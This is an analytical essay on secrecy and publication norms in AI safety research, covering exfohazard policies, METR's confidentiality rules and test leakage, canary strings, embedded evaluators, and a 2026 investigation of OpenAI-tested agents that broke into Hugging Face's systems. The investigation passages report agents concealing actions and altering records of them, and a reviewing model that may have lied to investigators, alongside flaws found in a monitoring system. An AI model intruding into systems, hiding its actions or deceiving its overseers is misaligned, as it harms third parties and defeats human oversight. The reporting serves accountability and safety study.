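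Orthogonal adopted a cautious policy from the start. Leake's launch announcement, *Orthogonal*, called Conjecture's policy a sensible precedent for sharing within the organization and "unlisted posts" a reasonable default for outside publication. On a fundraising site, Leake gives the default as "locked posts" instead. An unlisted post mainly avoids attracting attention, since anyone with the link can normally read it, whereas a locked post keeps out people without permission. Leake has also unlisted some of her own earlier posts because she was concerned about people being careless with exfohazards.

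When a reader asked what was good to publish, Leake made an exception for research on what goals an AI should have, as opposed to how to give it those goals. She included decision theory, embedded agency and infra-Bayesianism. One reader objected that a working theory of embedded agency could be very useful for controlling an AI's goals, and another thought that even discussing agency helped capabilities. MIRI had published work on these subjects while keeping much of its other research private. Even people who favour secrecy can therefore disagree about which topics are safe, which makes it hard for a network of trusted researchers to enforce a common rule.

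### Replies to Leake

Many of the replies disputed that alignment researchers know much that capabilities teams would want. One commenter thought it very difficult to come up with an idea that significantly helps capabilities. Leading developers hear more proposals than they can try, and mostly ignore them unless someone respected recommends them or has strong experimental evidence. On this view, developers lack knowledge of which ideas work.

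This is a good defense of posting speculative ideas on a forum, but H3 and Hyena show its limits. If what developers mainly lack is knowledge of what works, a published test that screens designs in minutes helps them more than another design. Interpretability researchers who produce such tests therefore have more reason to be cautious about publishing than those who only suggest an improvement.

Another commenter estimated that at least ten times as many people work directly on capabilities as on safety. If everyone is equally able, moving all the safety researchers into capabilities would speed up that work by less than 10%, and any accidental help from safety research should be smaller still. The commenter supposed that ending publication would make safety research half as fast. That figure was only a supposition, and averages are a poor guide to a rare result with a very large effect.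 Still, anyone who wants general secrecy has to explain why the accidental help to capabilities would outweigh such a large direct loss to safety.

People on the other side cite the same imbalance. In the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a reader said that any general advance in interpretability would mostly benefit capabilities, because more people would be looking for ways to apply it there. A larger group is more likely to find an application, but it is also more likely to have already found another route, in which case the advance adds less. The reader advised studying narrower subjects, such as how a model represents values, so that any use of the findings would probably be for alignment. Chan replied that much interpretability research aims at a general understanding of networks and should not be judged by whether it solves a specific problem.

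Secrecy may also make researchers worse at judging which of their ideas are dangerous. One reply to Leake pointed out that outsiders don't know what the leading companies have already tried, so they tend to overestimate how original their own insights are. Someone too frightened to test or mention an insight may go on believing it is powerful. Soares had proposed privacy as the cure for such fears at MIRI, but everyone in a private group could share the same fears if the group lacks up-to-date knowledge of capabilities.

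The same commenter thought that alignment researchers need outside criticism more than capabilities researchers do. A capabilities researcher can try an idea for better training and see whether the model's predictions improve, but there is no comparable test for a theory about how a future AI might deceive its developers, so alignment researchers depend more on other people to find mistakes. The commenter still favoured some privacy. High-trust groups could share work internally, consider the side effects, and then release it in stages, as many alignment organizations already did.

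Leake's approach would also be hard on newcomers. A reader of Hobbhahn and Chan's post, like the donor who had reviewed MIRI, feared that silence would put off potential researchers. A University of Melbourne academic pointed out that colleagues and students in machine learning would publish something whatever alignment groups decided, and would rather they published on interpretability than on capabilities. The academic expected them to choose projects that could advance both, but still considered this an improvement. Trusted circles can recruit through workshops, as MIRI did, but are unlikely to reach many people who are not already interested.

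### Interpretability since 2023

Evidence that studying a network's internals can help improve it has grown stronger. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, credits long and widespread study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements". This study has covered attention sinks, tokens that receive a great deal of attention despite carrying little meaning, and outlier values, the unusually large numbers that appear inside some networks. The essay acknowledges that much of this analysis may have been informal, relying on intuition and trial and error rather than the highly structured methods of most interpretability papers.

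This distinction affects how much alignment groups are to blame. Developers have their own reasons to study why attention behaves strangely, and would have done so even if every alignment organization had published nothing. The essay is better evidence for the general claim that understanding leads to improvement than for the claim that reverse engineering by safety researchers has sped up AI.

The essay also encourages researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analyzing a model to improving it. Such improvements can make a model safer as well as more capable. But Nanda had written in 2023 that he would feel sad if interpretability became a field where people won status by making models better. If researchers start to aim for improvements, a publication rule designed for accidental side effects will no longer be enough.

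Interpretability researchers continued to publish openly after H3 and Hyena. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) publicly set out the questions they thought the field should tackle next. The two lead authors worked at Apollo Research, a nonprofit that Hobbhahn had helped to found. Their co-authors, among them Nanda and Casper, included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, FAR.AI and several universities.

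A list of open problems fits the policy that Hobbhahn and Chan recommended, since it contains more questions than discoveries. Leake would presumably object that it draws attention to promising subjects. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind employed some of the people who wrote it, so keeping it private would have done more to exclude students and small nonprofits than to keep ideas from those companies. The same is true of any interpretability project that independent groups and companies work on together. A circle of trusted researchers that includes company staff can't keep its findings from the companies unless those staff agree to hide them from their employers.

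Timaeus, another nonprofit, does more theoretical work. It applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how systems such as neural networks learn, to alignment. In 2026, members of Timaeus and of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team founded Sequent, a larger nonprofit that hopes to make faster progress by automating research. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that fundamental insights, such as a successful theory of learning, should first be shared with a small group. Automation would make this approach harder to follow, because people would have to judge the side effects of many more findings in the same amount of time.

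## What evaluation groups keep private and what they publish

Evaluation groups test what AI systems can do, how they behave, and whether a company's safeguards would stop them from doing harm. One of the best known outside the companies is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that began inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center and became independent in late 2023. It aims to discover and publish evidence about the risks of advanced AI, but it still keeps a good deal of material private, for reasons largely unrelated to MIRI's fear of speeding up capabilities.

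A test becomes less useful once a model has seen the questions, so evaluators keep some of their tests private. They also need to see unreleased models and internal records, which companies show only to people who agree to keep them confidential. An evaluator can decide which tests to keep private, but it has to negotiate the terms of access with the company.

### Public and private tests

METR mostly tests AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. It holds back the code for most of HCAST, its main collection of software tasks, but has released complete code for some of those tasks and for all seven tasks in RE-Bench, which imitate the work of an AI researcher. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), tasks are available fairly widely inside the organization, and METR eventually publishes much of this work.

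A developer may collect a published task, or a solution that someone has posted, for training, and an agent with internet access may look up the answer during the test. A private task is no longer fully private once METR runs it on a model hosted on a company's servers, because the company then has a copy of the task and of the model's attempt. METR has to rely on the company not to train on either.

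The effect of a leak depends on what the test measures. A model that has memorized the answers to a test of hacking ability looks more dangerous than it is. But if a model recognizes a test of whether it will deceive its users, it may behave well only during the test, and so look safer than it is. Publishing tests of behaviour is therefore riskier for evaluators than publishing tests of ability.

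Outsiders can still check part of METR's work by running the public tasks on any released model and comparing their results with METR's. METR also publishes its methods and much of the data behind its headline measurements, so critics can redo the statistics. Only METR can compare a model's scores on public and private tasks, which is a rough way to detect memorization. Suppose a model solves 80% of 30 public tasks and 60% of 100 private ones that are equally hard. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty, so memorization is a reasonable suspicion. If the model solved 70% of the public tasks, chance would produce the smaller gap about a third of the time, and METR could conclude very little.

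Outsiders also can't look for mistakes in tasks they have never seen, and such mistakes can be serious. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) discusses ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the way the task requires. Readers can allow for this flaw because the developers disclosed it. A similar flaw in a private test may last much longer if nobody outside the organization can examine the test.

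### Canary strings

Evaluators who do publish tests often add a canary string, a long random marker that appears nowhere else. Developers can search their training data for the marker and remove any document that contains it. Evaluators can also ask a finished model to complete the marker. A model that completes it correctly almost certainly saw it in training, since the string is too long and random to guess.

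The best-known canary belongs to BIG-bench, a large public collection of language tests from 2022, and it did not work very well. OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, and it left the collection out of its reported results. Users later found that a version of GPT-4 and a model from Anthropic could reproduce the canary.

A canary keeps a test out of training data only if the developer chooses to filter for it. The filter misses copies without the canary, and people usually leave the canary out when they quote a question in a blog post, translate it or post a screenshot. Canaries are also an unreliable way to detect whether a model has trained on a test. A model may have trained on a web page that mentions the canary but contains no test questions, or on copies of the questions without the canary. Reciting the canary is therefore a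 good reason to investigate, but failing to recite it is weak evidence that the model hasn't trained on the test.

### Keeping writing about misalignment out of training data

Some alignment researchers want to use filters and canaries to keep text about misaligned AI out of models' training data. A language model learns from its training text how different kinds of characters behave. If most of that text's descriptions of AI systems show them deceiving people and seizing power, the model may behave that way when its developers give it the role of an AI assistant. Posts explaining how researchers monitor models might also help a later model avoid detection. Writers would mark such posts with canaries or block web crawlers, and developers would filter out the rest.

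In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report what they call the first controlled study of whether training on writing about AI affects how models behave. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying how much of the training text discussed AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models' behaviour notably worse, while adding documents about AI behaving well reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. One of the team, Kyle O'Brien, had previously led EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* study of filtering.

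Developers normally follow this initial training with post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. Tice and colleagues found that post-training weakened the effects but did not remove them. They recommend that developers consider alignment when choosing the initial training text, as well as during post-training.

The experiments are good evidence that the worry is real, at least in small models, but weaker evidence that alignment researchers should hide what they write. The fall from 45% to 9% came from adding favourable documents, which a developer can do without anyone withholding a post. The researchers also deliberately increased the amount of such text, so their results do not measure how much one forum contributes. Novels, films and news reports about dangerous AI would remain on the web even if every alignment researcher stopped publishing.

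Withholding the writing would lose outside criticism and newcomers, as Leake's critics described. Many newcomers now use AI systems to learn the subject, and a model trained without any writing about deception by AI would be a poor tutor and probably a poor assistant for detecting it. METR would face the problem with its own publications, which include a detailed account of AI agents trying to alter records of their actions.

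Filtering by developers would avoid most of these problems. Writers could mark sensitive posts with a canary and leave them open to human readers, and a developer could train one model without the marked text and keep another trained on it for safety research. But writers would depend on companies to honour the markers, which companies did not reliably do with BIG-bench. A post that explains exactly how to evade a particular monitoring system may be worth restricting anyway, since people could misuse it too.

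### Confidentiality inside METR

METR is much more secretive about the companies it works with than about tests. It has six confidentiality levels, twice as many as Conjecture had, ranging from public to restricted even within METR. The most restricted material includes an unreleased model's capabilities, the company that made it and the timing of METR's evaluation. Only researchers working on the evaluation may know these details or see the model's answers.

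METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they refer to "playful-panda lab" instead of naming the developer. METR also makes a separate secret copy of its testing software for each evaluation, because any changes could reveal something about the model.

New METR employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. The policy lists easy mistakes, such as putting a sensitive name in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room screen, or betting on public prediction markets on topics where METR may have inside knowledge. Saying that METR does not have access to a certain model can also leak information, because a listener can work out by elimination which models it does have access to. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses, and praises people who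 handle confidential material carefully. It does not publish the number of slips, and neither did Conjecture.

The policy also limits what staff say about companies in general. They can point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, or repeat a published finding that one model did better than another. But they are supposed to avoid sweeping remarks unless they are speaking officially, such as saying that every company's models are still far from being able to do a certain task. The restriction makes sense, because a listener would assume that someone at METR based the remark on unreleased models. However, it also keeps some of the best-informed people out of public arguments about how capable AI is, so the public has to rely more on METR's formal reports.

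METR can keep these promises only if its security is good. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole a key to its account for public models in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR published a description of both incidents and believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### Redactions, missing evidence and payment

METR did its early work with companies under nondisclosure agreements and had neither a right nor a duty to disclose its findings, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum. METR called the arrangements informal pilots and said it wanted formal agreements with guaranteed access. Readers who heard that METR had "evaluated" a model could easily have assumed that it had approved the release, which it had no power to do.

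By 2025, METR was reviewing companies' own safety reports and commenting on what they left out. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the full draft and the redacted version, so METR could tell readers whether the removed text mattered and whether Anthropic had good reason to remove it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models was very low.

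In May 2026, METR also published an unfavourable review of another Anthropic report, on the risk from AI that speeds up AI research (METR 2026). METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse and badly framed, and that people are poor at estimating this kind of thing. METR published this serious criticism even though it depended on Anthropic for access.

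METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points to a limit on this kind of scrutiny, since a company can withhold important evidence by leaving it out of a report instead of redacting it. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, but Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that it only summarized. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work, and did not assess whether Anthropic should have published it.

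METR takes no payment for its evaluations and accepts no donations from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not need the companies' money. It does accept large amounts of free use of their models, and only the companies can supply the unreleased ones. Refusing payment makes an evaluator less dependent on a company, but the company can still withdraw access.

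The clearest way to avoid pressure from developers is to test their models without their help. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers and three with no company involvement. Those three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which had released the models' weights. No company could veto or redact those reports, but METR could examine only what the developers had already made public.

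METR has tried to turn such lessons into common rules. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), its staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures progress in AI, learned the importance of disclosing who pays for a test. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult original problems by professional mathematicians. It kept most of the problems private so that developers could not train on them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems, compared with about 2% for the best earlier models. Epoch revised its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

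Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for Epoch did not know that OpenAI was paying for them. After a LessWrong user pointed this out in January 2025, Epoch admitted that it had made a mistake and said it should have negotiated harder to be open with contributors. Its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that it was holding back a separate set of problems to check the results.

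Keeping the problems secret from the public made it harder for anyone to check for favouritism, while OpenAI, the sponsor, could see many of them. If readers had known this in December, they could have treated the first o3 score with more caution, and contributors might have refused to write problems for OpenAI. None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, and the funding did not make Epoch publish only good news. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it reported a score of about 10%, though the version and computing power differed from those in OpenAI's test.

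When METR evaluates an unreleased model, it also hides which company it is working with until it publishes the evaluation. An evaluator can keep test details confidential for years with little harm, but readers need to know about its funding as soon as they see a score.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated the agents' behaviour with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice after their drafts raised questions about the data. They published their report on 26 August.

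OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were similar to questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, including what the agents' reasoning was and whether they had concealed their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the incident. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour had arisen in training, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

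For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, it supplied nearly 1,200, found with a simpler and broader search. Wijk and colleagues could then check for gaps by picking 100 random messages between agents and looking for the transcript that had produced each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. If they had written their final report after the planned two days, they would have relied on a much smaller set selected by the company.

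The team could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but it could ask for more data and it interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. It could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI said it had deactivated the model. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the break-in. Wijk and colleagues warned that the model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. METR took no payment for the investigation but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.

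OpenAI had agreed in advance that the team could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other nonpublic information. The team's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property. The team paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with special brackets. It also noted where OpenAI had removed details, such as part of the description of how the main model had been built and used. According to a statement on the cover, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the cuts noted in the text.

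OpenAI also gave general comments, and the team changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Readers cannot spot a softened sentence the way they can spot a marked redaction. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this had affected their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. Publishing the original wording of the main findings beside the final wording would have let readers judge how much the edits mattered, though OpenAI might not have allowed it.

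OpenAI published its own report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day. OpenAI had been able to draw on the team's investigation, but the team neither saw OpenAI's report beforehand nor checked its claims, so readers cannot treat the two reports as independent confirmation of each other. OpenAI's report covers damage to the company's own research systems, which the team had no mandate to examine. The team's report is the better source on how the agents reasoned and how reliable the evidence of their reasoning is. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) points out what OpenAI had still not disclosed after both reports came out.

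On LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators for the restrictive terms. The reader wanted companies to give a neutral body the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, and thought the law might have to require this after serious incidents. A body with that legal power would not have to worry that a company might not invite it back after a harsh report.

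The same evaluators accepted tighter limits in another project at OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Publishing only a summary was reasonable, because a detailed list of weaknesses would help attackers and possibly the agents. Hiding the fact that something was redacted is harder to justify, because that fact alone does not show readers how to exploit a weakness.

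### Publication rights of embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside researchers who would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". At the end of the month, the leading companies signed a White House accord that included independent evaluation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) noted that there was still no uniform set of rules and that evaluators had much less power than the companies they assessed.

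The promises were difficult to turn into contracts. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A contract that Reuters saw already prevented an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A trade secret may also be what a reader needs to judge a risk. For example, how a company trained a model can explain why the model misbehaves.

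More than 200 researchers signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have changed, at least for some evaluators. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got used to working together.

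Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group, although the researchers' letter opposed embedding evaluators who have other significant business with a company. If Faculty counts as a new evaluator, it has a financial reason to please Anthropic, and Anthropic can refuse to approve its report.

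In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. METR has since published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research that month. This is the best sign so far that an embedded evaluator can publish a report quickly, and it fits Anthropic's promise to give more freedom to evaluators it already knows.

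OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organizations, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments were narrower than those of a general auditor:

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI |
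|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo published the most detailed terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, which will list the questions the team could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

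Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's records, it can report the gap, subject to redaction. If the records are unavailable and OpenAI will not confirm the story, readers learn only that some evidence is missing. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company much control over the findings that are hardest to get from documents.

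| Work at OpenAI | What OpenAI can remove | What evaluators can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood's test of the monitoring system | Sensitive information, from a summary that is already broad | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| METR and Redwood's Hugging Face investigation | Any nonpublic information except the general scope and terms | Whether it removed anything important |
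| Apollo's embedded assessment | Confidential information, including evidence | How the redactions affect the conclusions |

Apollo's terms are better than those of the monitoring test, but the right to publish is less useful when an evaluator has limited access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but other critics made similar points. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal chat. If an employee not on the approved list approaches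 Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that it expected to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But an employee with damaging information has good reason not to want the company to know they talked. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. All three said that the new arrangements would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted to hide. Justified or not, the dismissals may make other employees less willing to talk.

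Transluce's terms are stricter than Apollo's because Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* noted that Goodfire will publish what it discovers, although its main readers will be OpenAI's staff. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment covers less than METR had proposed. By late November 2026, each evaluator's right to publish depended on its own agreement. The White House accord did not specify how evaluations should work, and the companies could still offer different terms to the next evaluator.
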